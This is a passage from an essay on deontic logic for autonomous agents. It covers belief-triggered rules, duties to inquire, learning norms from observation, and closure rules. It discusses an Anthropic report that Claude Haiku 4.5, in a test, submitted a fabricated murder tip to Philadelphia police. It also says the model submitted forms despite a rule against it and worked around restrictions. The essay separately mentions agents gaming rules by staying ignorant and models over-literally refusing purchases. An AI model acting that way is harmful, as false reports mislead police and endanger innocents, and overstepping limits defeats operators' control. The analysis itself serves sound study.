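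When the car is undecided, F(r|B c) never forbids the move and F(r|M c) always does. The M version protects the cyclist in the third row, but it also stops the car in the sixth, where there is no cyclist. If an ambulance is waiting behind, the undecided car breaks O(r|e) by obeying F(r|M c). Engesser and Ciabattoni avoid this conflict by rewriting the ambulance rule too, as O(r|B e ∧ ¬M c), which requires the move only when the car believes that an ambulance is behind it and has ruled out a cyclist. The two rewritten rules cannot apply together, so nobody has to rank them. An undecided car that stays put now breaks neither rule, even if the lane was empty and the patient in the ambulance died while waiting.

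Engesser and Ciabattoni call rules of this kind "local". They are useful in practice because the car can always tell whether they apply. In their logic, an agent has full access to its own beliefs, so a car that cannot rule out a cyclist also believes that it cannot. If it also believes the rule, it concludes that moving right is forbidden. Being wrong about the cyclist can no longer make the car break the rule, although it may still break the rule if it is wrong about the law.

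Real software only approximates this. A detector reports a probability that is never exactly zero, so a literal reading of F(r|M c) would always forbid the car from moving right. Somebody has to choose the probability below which a cyclist counts as ruled out.

### Ten miners and two shafts

The choice between these versions depends on an older dispute in moral philosophy, which both sides usually discuss using a case Donald Regan published in 1980. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Water is rising. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and the lowest miner drowns. The table gives the number of survivors.

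| Act | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Most people think the rescuers ought to block neither, even though the rescuers know that one of the other two acts would save all ten miners. Compared with blocking neither, blocking A saves one more miner if they are there and nine fewer if they are not. If p is the probability that they are in A, blocking it saves 10p miners on average, which exceeds the 9 saved by blocking neither only when p is above 0.9. How sure the rescuers must be before they act on a belief therefore depends on the stakes, and a designer can set the car's threshold for "ruled out" in the same way.

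Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, turn the case into a logical puzzle. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A; if they are in B, we ought to block B; and they are in one or the other. It seems to follow that either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the judgement that we ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the step from "if P then Q" and P to Q, is not generally valid for such sentences, although most everyday uses are safe. Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, continues this line of work and adopts their idea that "ought" is always relative to a body of information.

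This should worry a programmer, because factual detachment, the step that turns O(r|e) and e into O r, has the same form. A less drastic solution is to distinguish two senses of "ought". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points to an "objective" sense, in which you ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, so it is false that you ought to block neither. If the two conditionals use that sense and "block neither" uses another, which takes the rescuers' ignorance into account, there is no contradiction and we can keep modus ponens. In the car's rule base, this means storing F(r|c) and F(r|M c) as two different rules and never treating a conclusion from one as a conclusion from the other.

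### What "ought" depends on

Distinguishing two senses of "ought" leaves open which one determines what the rescuers really ought to do. Objectivists, among them Peter Graham, hold that it depends on the facts. Their best evidence is how people take advice. If a foreman arrives and says, "You ought to block A, I can hear them down there," he seems to be correcting the rescuers. If it had been true all along that they ought to block neither, he would have had nothing to correct.

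The main objection to the objectivist view is the miners case. A conscientious rescuer blocks neither shaft, so on this view she knowingly does something wrong, and it is odd for a moral theory to imply that about a conscientious person. Graham answers that some wrongs are worse than others. Letting one miner drown is a lesser wrong than letting ten drown, and a conscientious person will commit the lesser wrong for certain to avoid an even chance of the greater. If a car's rules are fact-triggered and its cyclist rule has the greater weight, the car does the same thing when it holds up the ambulance because it can't rule out a cyclist. This seems to me a good reply, though it means accepting that "what you ought to do" is not what a sensible agent should aim at.

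Subjectivists say that what one ought to do depends on what one believes, a view H. A. Prichard defended in a 1932 lecture. They can argue that an "ought" must be able to guide the person it applies to. Way and Whiting point out in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* that this argument depends on the premise that you ought to do something only if you can do it for the reasons that make it what you ought to do. The rescuers can block A, but they can't block it for the reason that the miners are there, since they don't know that.

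But suppose a rescuer has a strong but baseless hunch that the miners are in A. Subjectivism implies that he ought to block A, and if they are in B, he kills all ten of them while doing his duty. The usual reply is that his fault came earlier, when he formed the belief or failed to check it. We can blame him for that without saying that he ought to have acted against his convictions. This reply depends on a second duty, about forming beliefs, without which subjectivism is hard to defend.

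On the evidence-based view, which Michael Zimmerman and Benjamin Kiesewetter defend in different forms, one ought to do what is best given the available evidence, whatever one happens to believe, so a hunch makes no difference. (Zimmerman was an objectivist until Frank Jackson's case of a doctor choosing among three drugs, which has the same structure as the miners case, changed his mind.) The foreman is a difficulty for this view, because he speaks from evidence that the rescuers don't have and still seems to be right about what they ought to do. Kiesewetter answers, roughly, that the evidence that counts is what the agent will have when the time comes to act, and the rescuers have the foreman's evidence once he has spoken.

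The three views come apart most clearly when the miners are in B and the rescuers are mistaken about it.

| The rescuers' situation, with the miners in B | Facts | Beliefs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have no idea which shaft | Block B | Block neither | Block neither |
| A map makes A 95 percent likely, and they believe it | Block B | Block A | Block A |
| They feel sure it is A, for no reason | Block B | Block A | Block neither |

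The last row suggests a fourth version of the cyclist rule, which forbids moving right if the available sensor data do not rule out a cyclist. Suppose the camera recorded a cyclist, but a software fault dropped the frame before it reached the planner. If the planner then believes that the lane is clear and the car moves right, the car complies with F(r|M c) but breaks the fourth version. An auditor can also check this version from the sensor logs, without reconstructing what the planner believed. Its weak point is the word "available", because the data might be in the car's own memory or on a roadside unit that the car could have queried, and the rule has to specify which of these counts.

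A designer can leave open who is right about "ought". If she is encoding an existing law, she has to find out whether it refers to facts or to beliefs. If the law forbids moving right when a cyclist is there, replacing c with B c changes it in the car's favour, which she has no authority to do. When she writes the car's own operating instructions, she is free to choose, and a belief-triggered rule is the sensible choice because the car can follow it. The car should then have both rules: F(r|c) as the standard for judging what it did, and F(r|M c), with a sensible threshold, as the instruction it follows.

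### Obligations that begin with knowledge

Some rules make little sense if facts alone trigger them. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan describe a doctor, Uma, whose neighbour Sam is ill. They hold that she has no obligation to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her about the illness. If the illness alone created the duty, doctors would often be in breach without knowing it. The cyclist rule is different because a car can usually comply by staying where it is when the facts are uncertain, whereas being careful would not enable Uma to treat someone she doesn't know is ill.

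Their logic represents the world as a history, a list of everything that has happened so far. Each agent sees only some of the events, and its own list has a clock tick in place of each one it misses. An agent cannot distinguish two histories that give it the same list. Every complete history has a value, and an action is "good" at some point if all the best continuations from there include it. An agent is obliged to perform an action if no one else can and the action is good in every history the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Before Ann's visit, what Uma has seen is compatible with Sam being well, so treating him is not good in all of those histories and she has no obligation. Treating him is already good in the actual history, so an objectivist would say she has a duty to do it.

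Ann's message changes this only if there is no possible history in which Ann says that her father is ill when he isn't. If Ann might be lying, Uma still doesn't know that he is ill, so the definition gives her no obligation. That is too strict for a doctor and unworkable for a car, so Pacuit and colleagues add a weaker notion. A default obligation requires only that the action is good in the histories the agent considers most plausible. Default obligations can be wrong, and new information can cancel them. In another of their examples, Uma is about to inject a patient with the drug that has the better record for his condition, but she doesn't know that he is allergic to it. She therefore has a default obligation to give him the wrong drug. The nurse, Rebecca, knows about the allergy and Uma's plan, so she has an obligation to tell Uma.

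The car could have a rule like Uma's, which forbids moving right only if the car knows that a cyclist is there. Since nobody can know what is false, the car could break this rule only if a cyclist was there and the car believed it. Criminal offences that require knowledge have this form. In *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, Grossi, Kooi and colleagues give a logic for how new knowledge brings a conditional obligation into force.

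Knowledge-based duties can also leave nobody obliged to act. Pacuit and colleagues analyse the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when 38 neighbours supposedly saw or heard the attack and nobody called the police for 35 minutes. Later reporting found that number greatly exaggerated, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Each neighbour knew that somebody called in all the best histories, but in some of those the caller was somebody else. Calling was therefore not good, in the defined sense, for any one of them, and none had even a default obligation. Similarly, a fleet of driverless taxis could all pass an injured cyclist and still comply with their rule, if each is programmed to stop only when it believes that it, in particular, ought to. The operator can prevent this by assigning the duty, for example to the first taxi to detect the cyclist.

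### Knowing that some act complies

Uma doesn't know whether she has a duty, whereas the rescuers don't know which act would fulfil theirs. John Horty devised three puzzles about the second kind of ignorance, using stit logic, a logic of action whose name abbreviates "sees to it that". *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes them. Someone puts a coin on a table and hides it. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. Only the payoffs differ between the puzzles. In Horty's original theory, the agent ought to do whatever is common to all the available acts that are best given how the coin actually lies.

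| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | What the agent knows it objectively ought to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €0 | €5 | Bet, and bet correctly |
| 2 | €10 | €0 | €10 | Nothing about whether to bet |
| 3 | €10 | €0 | €0 | Bet, and bet correctly |

In the first puzzle, the theory implies that the agent knows it ought to bet, because a correct bet beats not betting whichever way the coin lies. This would lead it to take a gamble it has no duty to take. In the second, the agent obviously should not bet, since it can have the €10 without any risk, but the theory does not imply this. In the third, which is the most useful to someone building an agent, the agent knows that it ought to win but has no act that it knows will win.

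Suppose roadworks have closed one of two lanes and mud covers the signs. The car knows that one lane is legal, but not which one. A planner that checks whether a legal act exists will find that one does, and may then pick a lane. It should instead check whether there is a particular act that the car knows to be legal, and in this case there is none.

Horty's solution distinguishes types of act. "Bet heads" is one type, although it wins in one situation and loses in another. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, use such types to define a knowledge-based sense of ability. Roughly, an agent is able to win only if a single type of act wins in all the situations the agent can't tell apart. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that types solve the puzzles, but object that they restrict what the models can represent about an agent's knowledge and that nobody has found a finite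 set of axioms for the result. The lack of such axioms matters to anyone who wants to check the agent with a theorem prover.

They instead keep Horty's original "ought" as the objective one and use a second, subjective "ought". Under the subjective one, an act is ruled out if some other act does at least as well in every situation the agent cannot tell apart, and better in at least one. In the first puzzle no act is ruled out, so the agent has no duty to bet. In the second, both bets are ruled out by not betting, so the agent ought not to bet. In the third, not betting is ruled out by both bets, so the agent ought to bet but has no duty to win.

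The miners case is the first puzzle with 9 in place of 5, and this test does not settle it. Blocking A does better than blocking neither if the miners are in A, so the test does not eliminate it, and the logic permits a rescuer to risk ten lives on a guess. Ruling that out requires some way of weighing the possibilities. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) defines an obligation as the available act with the highest expected value. It treats every situation the agent considers possible as equally likely, so it favours blocking neither, which saves 9 lives against an expected 5, but it cannot yet represent a rescuer who is 95 percent sure where the miners are. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2021) adds a third, belief-based "ought" and uses probabilities for the beliefs.

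Some philosophers go further and use cases like the rescuers' to argue against the idea that objective "oughts" have more authority than subjective ones. The rescuers know that they objectively ought to block the shaft the miners are in. Blocking that shaft is a way of blocking a shaft, so it seems they also know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, which they had better not do. Spencer uses a puzzle of this kind in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*. *Monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020) replies that the puzzle considers only what happens in the best possible worlds. Even if some way of blocking a shaft is best, the way you would actually do it may be bad. Designers face the same danger on either view. Software that breaks goals into steps will readily turn "block the right shaft" into "block a shaft" and then choose one. It should not do this with a fact-triggered duty unless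 it knows how to fulfil the original duty.

### Complying by staying ignorant

The easiest way to comply with F(r|B c) is to remove the car's camera. Without it, the car never believes that a cyclist is there, so it can move right at any time without breaking the rule. Worse sensors would improve a manufacturer's compliance record. Uma could do something similar by disconnecting her doorbell.

F(r|M c) removes that temptation, because a car without a camera cannot rule out a cyclist and so may not move right at all. But it creates another, because a car can comply by concluding that the lane is clear whenever it is unsure, so that it is never in the state that triggers the ban. Engineers could cause this unintentionally. If they tune the perception and planning software together, and count only breaches of F(r|M c) and delays to ambulances, the tuning rewards an overconfident detector.

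One might keep the fact-triggered rule and excuse agents that didn't know better. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen start from this position in their 2019 paper, where they say that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but that we should excuse them if they do not know how. This excuse has the same weakness as the belief-triggered rule, because it too helps agents more if they deliberately avoid learning. For example, we would not excuse a surgeon who didn't know how to stop bleeding because he had skipped the lectures on it.

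### The duty to inquire

The usual fix is to add a separate duty to find out. In another example from Pacuit and colleagues, Mary has a heart attack while she is a patient in a hospital. The hospital "cannot plead ignorance" as Uma could, because it has an obligation to be aware of her condition at all times.

Writing such a duty as "the car ought to know that a cyclist is there" causes a problem in standard deontic logic. Knowing something implies that it is true, and in that logic whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so the formula implies that a cyclist ought to be there. Lennart Åqvist pointed out this problem in 1967. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic avoids it by not allowing beliefs as the content of an obligation, so it cannot state a duty to hold a belief, but it can state a duty to act. If l stands for "the car scans its right side", then O(l|M c ∧ M ¬c)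 requires a scan whenever the car is undecided about c.

That rule still depends on a belief, so the over-confident car escapes it too, because it is never undecided and never has to look. A duty to inquire that begins only when the agent suspects something does not bind the agents that most need it. It is better to tie the duty to something the agent cannot be ignorant of, most obviously its own plan (Engesser and Ciabattoni likewise assume that an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are correct). The rule is then that the car must scan before every move to the right. As a record with a deadline, this is (x, O(l), r, fine₃), where x means "the car plans to move right". The car breaks the rule if it moves before it has scanned. The hospital's duty similarly begins when the patient is admitted, whether or not anybody suspects a heart attack.

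The designer must also say what ends the duty to inquire, and she again has to choose between facts and beliefs, as with the cyclist rule. If the duty ends only when the car has found out the truth, a car that scans carefully but is deceived by a reflection remains in breach, which is the strictness she wanted to avoid. If it ends when the car has formed a belief, the car can satisfy it by guessing. The remaining option is to end the duty when the car has completed a scan of a specified quality, whatever the result. A car that is still undecided after the scan has then met its duty, and F(r|M c) keeps it where it is. To stop the car from guessing at that point, the designer can add the evidence-based version, which lets it treat the lane as clear only if the scan supports that belief.

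How good the scan must be depends on what more looking could achieve. In the miners case, knowing for certain where the miners are would save 10 of them instead of 9, so the rescuers should not send someone to look if doing so would let the water drown two. Even an inquiry that does no harm is pointless if it could not change the decision. Following the opinion of a passer-by who is right four times in five would save 8 miners on average, which is still fewer than 9, so the rescuers would block neither shaft whatever he said. It seems reasonable to regard the duty as met when no further inquiry the agent could make in time could both change what it does and do more good than harm. If a parked van blocks the car's view of the lane, scanning again from the same spot will not help, but rolling forward a metre might.

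The hospital's duty never ends in this way while Mary is a patient, because a check at noon doesn't show whether she needs treatment at one o'clock. Pacuit and colleagues leave her case outside their formal logic and describe it as a task for the institution, which must set up procedures so that somebody always knows which patient needs treatment. The institution also needs rewards and penalties, because its staff may not all value the same outcomes. Similarly, the car can scan before each move, but it can't fit itself with a camera that works in the rain, so the duty to make sure that a scan can show a cyclist has to fall on its maker.

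## Learning which norms hold, and what to do where no rule is known

A car that scans its right side before every move can still break the cyclist rule if nobody has given it the rule. The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the car has its norms from the start. An agent that travels, or that joins a system built by strangers, has to find out which norms hold there, and it can be wrong about them just as it can be wrong about whether a cyclist is there.

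Suppose a driverless car in a new city stops at a red light and needs to turn right. Some cities allow a right turn on red after a full stop, and others forbid it. The car could learn the rule from its operator or from the traffic code. Failing that, it could infer the rule from seeing the police fine someone for the turn, or from watching what other drivers do.

### Being told

*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the agent is given each norm while it is running, as an explicit rule separate from its program. Under one such norm, a rescue robot that enters a room must message the other agents before it leaves. At each step the agent looks for an action that complies with all its current norms, first among the actions it would have chosen anyway. If none of those complies, it may take any action that does, including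 one it would never have chosen by itself.

They also separate identifying a norm from adopting it. The agent first comes to believe that the norm exists and then decides whether to follow it. This distinction helps explain violations, because a car that runs a red light may be disobeying a rule it received but chose not to adopt, or it may never have received the rule and need to be given it.

In this framework, an agent complies if it follows the norms in its own set. A car that stores last year's traffic rules can follow all of them and still break this year's. Whoever sends the rules should therefore attach each rule's issuing authority, territory, and start and end dates, so that the car can at least detect when a rule is out of date or from the wrong city.

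### Reading the rule

A language model can read a traffic code directly, so no one has to translate it into rules by hand. But it can also misread the code or repeat an outdated rule from its training data.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) measured errors of this kind in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before a language model writes the answer. They asked the tools just over 200 legal questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. When asked which standard American courts apply to abortion regulations, one tool gave the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The database still contains many older cases, so a search by topic will easily find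 an overruled standard.

Agents can also err by following a rule too literally. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compares language models with people in situations where following an instruction to the letter makes little sense. In one, a shopper may spend at most $10 on flour and finds it priced at $10.01. Most people would buy the flour, but nearly all the models refused. Prompting the models with ethical frameworks did not help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Training them on human decisions and the reasons people gave for them worked much better. Whether such a refusal is an error depends on the rule. Going a cent over a household budget is harmless, but a bank would want its software to refuse a transfer that is even a cent over the limit.

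Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) built *NormAd*, about 2,600 short stories about social etiquette in 75 countries. A model has to judge whether the behaviour in each story is acceptable, given only the name of the country, a general value, or the relevant norm in full. Even when given the full norm, the best model was right 81.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for people. The models also recognised behaviour that followed a norm more easily than behaviour that broke one, although an agent that has to avoid violations most needs to recognise the latter.

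All three studies tested models that are now one or more generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The studies are more useful for deciding what to test. Before letting a model supply the car's rules, an engineer should ask it about a rule the city has repealed, a rule with an exception, and an act that clearly breaks a rule, then check the answers against the current code. The check is much quicker if the model quotes the provision and its date.

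### Sanctions and conduct

Often there is no written rule, or the agent has no access to it. The agent can then look for sanctions. If a police officer fines a driver for turning on red, onlookers have good evidence of a rule against it. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) points out that this method works well where violations are common and visibly punished, but is difficult or impossible to use where most agents comply. In a city where nobody turns on red, a newcomer will see no fines for it, and if it relies on fines to learn the rule, it will probably learn it only by being fined itself.

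That paper, by Oren and Meneguzzi, therefore looks at agents that comply. The observer works out another agent's goal and which plans would have achieved it, then compares those plans with what the agent did. Suppose hospital porters keep taking a long corridor to the pharmacy when a shorter one is open. This suggests that the short corridor is prohibited, because it would also have taken them to the pharmacy. The observer has to consider where the porters are going, since they would have no reason to use the short corridor if they were going to the kitchen and it didn't lead there.

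The basic form of this approach cannot easily handle a porter who occasionally breaks the rule, because a single trip down the short corridor contradicts the prohibition. Oren and Meneguzzi extend it so that the observer counts exceptions and tolerates them up to a threshold. The designer has to choose that threshold, with little to base the choice on.

### Weighing a candidate norm

Cranefield, Savarimuthu, Meneguzzi and Oren replaced the threshold with probabilities. Their method, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) summarises in a review of norm identification, uses both compliance and violation as evidence. It calculates the odds that a candidate norm exists against the possibility that there is no norm. According to the review, agents using it began to behave compliantly after few observations. In outline, the observer does the following:

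1. List the candidate norms, for example "turning right on red is forbidden", together with the alternative that there is no such norm.
2. Assign each candidate starting odds against that alternative.
3. For each thing observed, estimate how probable it would be if the candidate norm held, and how probable if there were no norm.
4. Divide the first probability by the second, and multiply the odds by the result.
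5. Repeat for every observation, and convert the final odds into a probability.

The third step accounts for violations. If the observer assumed that everyone always obeys, a driver turning on red would have probability 0 under the norm, and a single sighting would rule the norm out permanently. Allowing for some disobedience means that a sighting only lowers the odds that the norm holds.

In an invented example, the car does not know whether turning right on red is forbidden, so it starts at a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. It assumes that 60 percent of drivers who want to turn find a gap and go if the turn is allowed, and that half of those hold back if it is forbidden, so only 30 percent go.

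| What a driver does | Probability if forbidden | Probability if not | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on red | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| Waits for green | 0.7 | 0.4 | 7/4 |

The car now sees five drivers turn on red, each at a different junction. Each sighting halves the odds that the turn is forbidden, so they fall to 1 to 32, which is a probability of 1/33, or about 0.03.

Drivers who wait are also evidence, but a carelessly written program will miss them because nothing happens. If seven more drivers signal right and wait, the odds that the turn is forbidden rise from 1/32 to about 1.6, which brings the probability back up to 0.61. A car that records only the turns will always conclude that turning is allowed if it watches for long enough, because some drivers eventually turn even where it is forbidden.

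Sanctions fit into the same calculation. If the police fine drivers on 20 percent of forbidden turns and, for unrelated reasons such as a broken light, on 1 percent of lawful turns, one fine multiplies the odds that the turn is forbidden by 20, which outweighs four ordinary sightings. An unpunished turn multiplies those odds by about 0.8 (0.80 divided by 0.99). The absence of a fine is therefore weak evidence that the turn is lawful, unless the police punish most violations.

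### Five drivers or one

Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the observations are independent given whether the turn is forbidden. Suppose the five drivers were in a single queue. The first decided for himself, and the other four followed the driver in front without thinking about the law. They would have turned whether or not it was forbidden, so their turning has probability 1 either way and leaves the odds unchanged. Only the first driver's turn counts as evidence, so the odds that the turn is forbidden are 1 to 2, a probability of 1/3.

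Partial copying gives a result in between. If each of the four later drivers copies the car ahead half the time and otherwise decides alone, each turns with probability 0.65 if the turn is forbidden and 0.8 if it is not.

| How the last four drivers decided | Final odds | Probability that the turn is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 1 to 32 | 0.03 |
| Half the time by copying | about 1 to 4.6 | 0.18 |
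| Always by copying | 1 to 2 | 0.33 |

A car that assumes independence puts the probability of a ban at 0.03 in all three cases. After watching the queue, this estimate is eleven times too low, even though the car's observations and arithmetic are correct. The error grows with longer queues. If the car watched twenty cars following one another, its estimate would fall below one in a million, while the evidence would still support 1/3.

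An engineer can reduce the problem by counting a queue as one observation and by giving more weight to drivers who could not see each other. Observing vehicles at separate junctions does not help if they run the same software. Five driverless taxis from one company, seen on five different days, reflect one decision by the company's engineers. If those engineers programmed the taxis to learn from other traffic, the taxis may have learned the behaviour from a queue.

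Social norms are less simple, because a custom can come into existence through copying. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) studies agents in Markov games, models in which the actions of several agents together determine what happens next. Newcomers learned norms quickly by watching experienced agents, and groups that began without any norms converged on shared ones. The experiments included no sanctions, although the paper notes that sanctions provide both evidence of a norm and a motive to comply with it. If everyone in an office comes to believe that people don't take calls at their desks, and acts on that belief, it eventually becomes the norm. Traffic law is different, because turning on red can be illegal even if everyone in a city believes it is legal.

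Strong evidence for a rule also makes the car slower to adjust when the rule changes. Suppose the car has seen 20 independent turns, so that its odds of a ban are about 1 to 1,000,000, and the city then bans the turn. If 3 in 10 drivers disobey, as the example assumes, the car needs about 75 more observations on average before it thinks a ban more likely than not. If it instead assumes a 1 percent chance each month that the rule has switched, its probability of a ban never starts a month below 0.01, and about 25 observations are enough. Checking the city's announcements would be faster still.

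### When no rule is known

Even after learning which norms hold, the agent may have none that covers an action it is considering. Whether it may go ahead depends on how it interprets the absence of a norm.

An agent that treats an act as permitted because it knows of no norm against it is relying on weak permission. The less the agent has learned, the more weak permissions it has, so a car with an empty rule base has weak permission for everything. When the car learns a prohibition, it loses a weak permission without any conflict arising. A strong permission comes from a norm that expressly allows the act, and it does not vanish in this way. If the car holds a norm that allows a turn and then receives one that forbids it, somebody has to decide which norm prevails.

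The rule "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" is called a closure rule because it closes the gaps in a set of norms. It is sound if the set is complete. A legislature can make the rule true of its own code by enacting it, and many legal systems come close to doing this for private citizens. English law reverses the rule for public authorities, which need legal authority for what they do. An agent that applies the rule to its own list of prohibitions must also assume that the list is complete, a factual claim that can easily be false.

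The closure rule is implicit in some systems. For example, van Riemsdijk and colleagues require an agent with no norms to behave exactly as it would have done anyway. This is sensible if the purpose is to leave the agent alone where no rule applies, but an agent that has not yet received the rules will also act as though there were none.

The absence of a sign can mean that an action is permitted in one place and forbidden in another. In most of New York State, a driver may turn right on red unless a sign forbids it, but in New York City she may do so only where a sign allows it. A self-driving car at a junction with no sign therefore needs a different default inside the city than outside it.

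Alrawagfeh (2015), in *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents*, objects that most earlier work on norms in planning assumed that agents know every norm, and so treated any act that is not prohibited as permitted. A newcomer that does not know whether an act is prohibited cannot conclude that it is permitted. His agents therefore treat an act as "unknown" until they have identified it as prohibited, obligatory or permitted. This gives them a reason to learn permissions, which they infer from acts that others perform regularly without being sanctioned.

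That inference is risky because on many motorways most drivers slightly exceed the limit and nobody stops them, but the limit is still the law. The Bayesian calculation handles this better, provided it uses a realistic estimate of how rarely the police enforce the limit.

A designer who uses probabilities can define "unknown" as a range, such as 0.05 to 0.95. The car that treated the queue as one sighting is at 0.33, so it classes the turn as unknown, while the car that assumed independence is at 0.03 and treats the turn as permitted. But a single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A car that has seen nothing and a car that has seen conflicting evidence may both be at 0.5. Another method in the *Pinocchio* review uses Dempster–Shafer theory, which also lets an agent give weight to "either forbidden or not, I can't tell". A car with no evidence gives all its weight to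 that option, and it has much more to gain from another hour of watching than the car with conflicting evidence.

| What the car does when no rule is known | Where the turn is forbidden | Where the turn is allowed | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it as permitted | Breaks the law at red lights until someone intervenes | Makes no error | None that the car can see |
| Treats it as forbidden | Complies | Holds up traffic at every red light | Loses every lawful act that nobody listed |
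| Treats it as unknown | Waits and asks | Waits and asks, then turns | Somebody has to answer |

Forbidding everything unlisted is not enough as a policy, because waiting is also an act. If no norm expressly permits the car to wait, waiting is forbidden too, and the car has no permitted act left. A designer who chooses this default has to make sure that at least one expressly permitted act is available in every situation.

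Asking about every unlisted act becomes impractical when agents carry out many tasks. In an article for The Conversation, republished by PhillyVoice, Drexel University law professor Anat Lior calculates that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and go wrong once in 10,000, they will make about 100 mistakes a day. Suppose that one task in twenty (an invented figure) involves an unlisted act. Agents that asked every time would send 50,000 questions a day to prevent at most 100 mistakes, and the people answering would soon approve everything without reading it. So it makes sense for agents to ask only about unlisted acts that are hard to undo or that affect somebody outside the task, and to do the rest without asking.

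### The Philadelphia tip

In July 2026 a language model with a list of forbidden acts did something harmful that the list did not mention. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by the AI company's Claude models. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have.

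Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The page included a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and, according to the police, told them about it on 7 October (PhillyVoice gives 8 October). The police called the delay unacceptable.

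The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report on the instructions given to the model. The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions".

In the Philadelphia test, Haiku 4.5 had no rule against submitting forms. Some press accounts, such as UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*, wrongly report that it had to fill in forms up to the last stage and not submit them. That instruction comes from a different test of the same model, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* makes clear. In that test, the model submitted several times despite the rule, according to Anthropic because it expected another confirmation page. If that account is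 right, the model made a mistake of fact about what the button would do, and a clearer rule would not have prevented it.

Arguably, the ban on submitting "anything destructive" covered the tip. A false tip can waste detectives' time or send them after an innocent person, even though it deletes nothing. Anthropic remarked that the instructions did not rule out form submissions, but this concerns forms in general and leaves open whether this submission was destructive. As with "vehicle" in the park rule, somebody has to decide what "destructive" covers.

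Norms also came from outside the list, and leaving an act out of an instruction does not make it permitted under other rules. Pennsylvania, for example, makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when one knows one has none. How the law should treat a model, or its operator, that may not have known this is a question about judging violations.

Lior holds that the model "treated a list of forbidden actions as the full boundary of acceptable behavior". On her reading, it sincerely applied the closure rule. That would explain what happened, but so would several other readings.

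| What the model may have done | Kind of error | Change to make in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Concluded that anything not on the list was permitted | Mistake about the norms | State that the list is incomplete |
| Never considered whether submitting was permitted | No belief either way | Require a check of each act against the rules |
| Treated a live form as practice material | Mistake of fact | State that the police read the form |
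| Decided that a false tip is not destructive | Misclassification | Define "destructive" to include false reports |

Submitting the form is roughly as likely on each of these accounts, so it hardly changes the odds between them. The blank name and contact boxes are only weak evidence that the model was obeying the ban on entering personal data, since the boxes were optional and a model that paid no attention to the ban might also have left them empty. The reruns would be better evidence, as long as the engineers compared each one with a rerun that adds an unrelated warning of similar length, since any extra warning might make the model more cautious.

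Search Engine Journal reports that, in Anthropic's view, the model seems to have been producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says it may revise this view after further analysis. This partly supports the third row, but a model could also write an example while believing the form was live. The Russian article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cautions that a model's explanations of its actions are not enough to establish its motives reliably. So even a transcript in which Haiku 4.5 wrote "forms are not on the list" would not settle the question.

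Another explanation is "persistence", where a model that cannot complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes Anthropic as applying the term to most of the behaviours in its report. Persistence fits the incident in which a practice copy of a government form failed to load and a model submitted the real one, but it fits the false tip poorly, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that the model was stuck or that a restriction was blocking it.

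The designers' error is easier to identify than the model's. They gave the agent a list of prohibitions and sent it to randomly chosen pages, where nobody could know in advance which actions would be possible. Such a list is safest when its author can foresee the options, as on a closed test site. Adding "do not submit forms" would prevent the next false tip, but it would not cover a live chat window or an emergency call button.

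Lior recommends telling agents what they may do as well as what they may not. For this test, the designers could have expressly permitted reading pages and drafting text, and treated everything else as unknown until a person approved it. They would still have had to choose carefully when the agent must ask. The rule "Ask before doing anything that affects real people" fails if the model mistakes the police form for a practice form. "Ask before sending anything to a live website" is better, because the browser software can detect and hold the submission whatever the model believes about the page.

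## Choosing an act when the facts are uncertain

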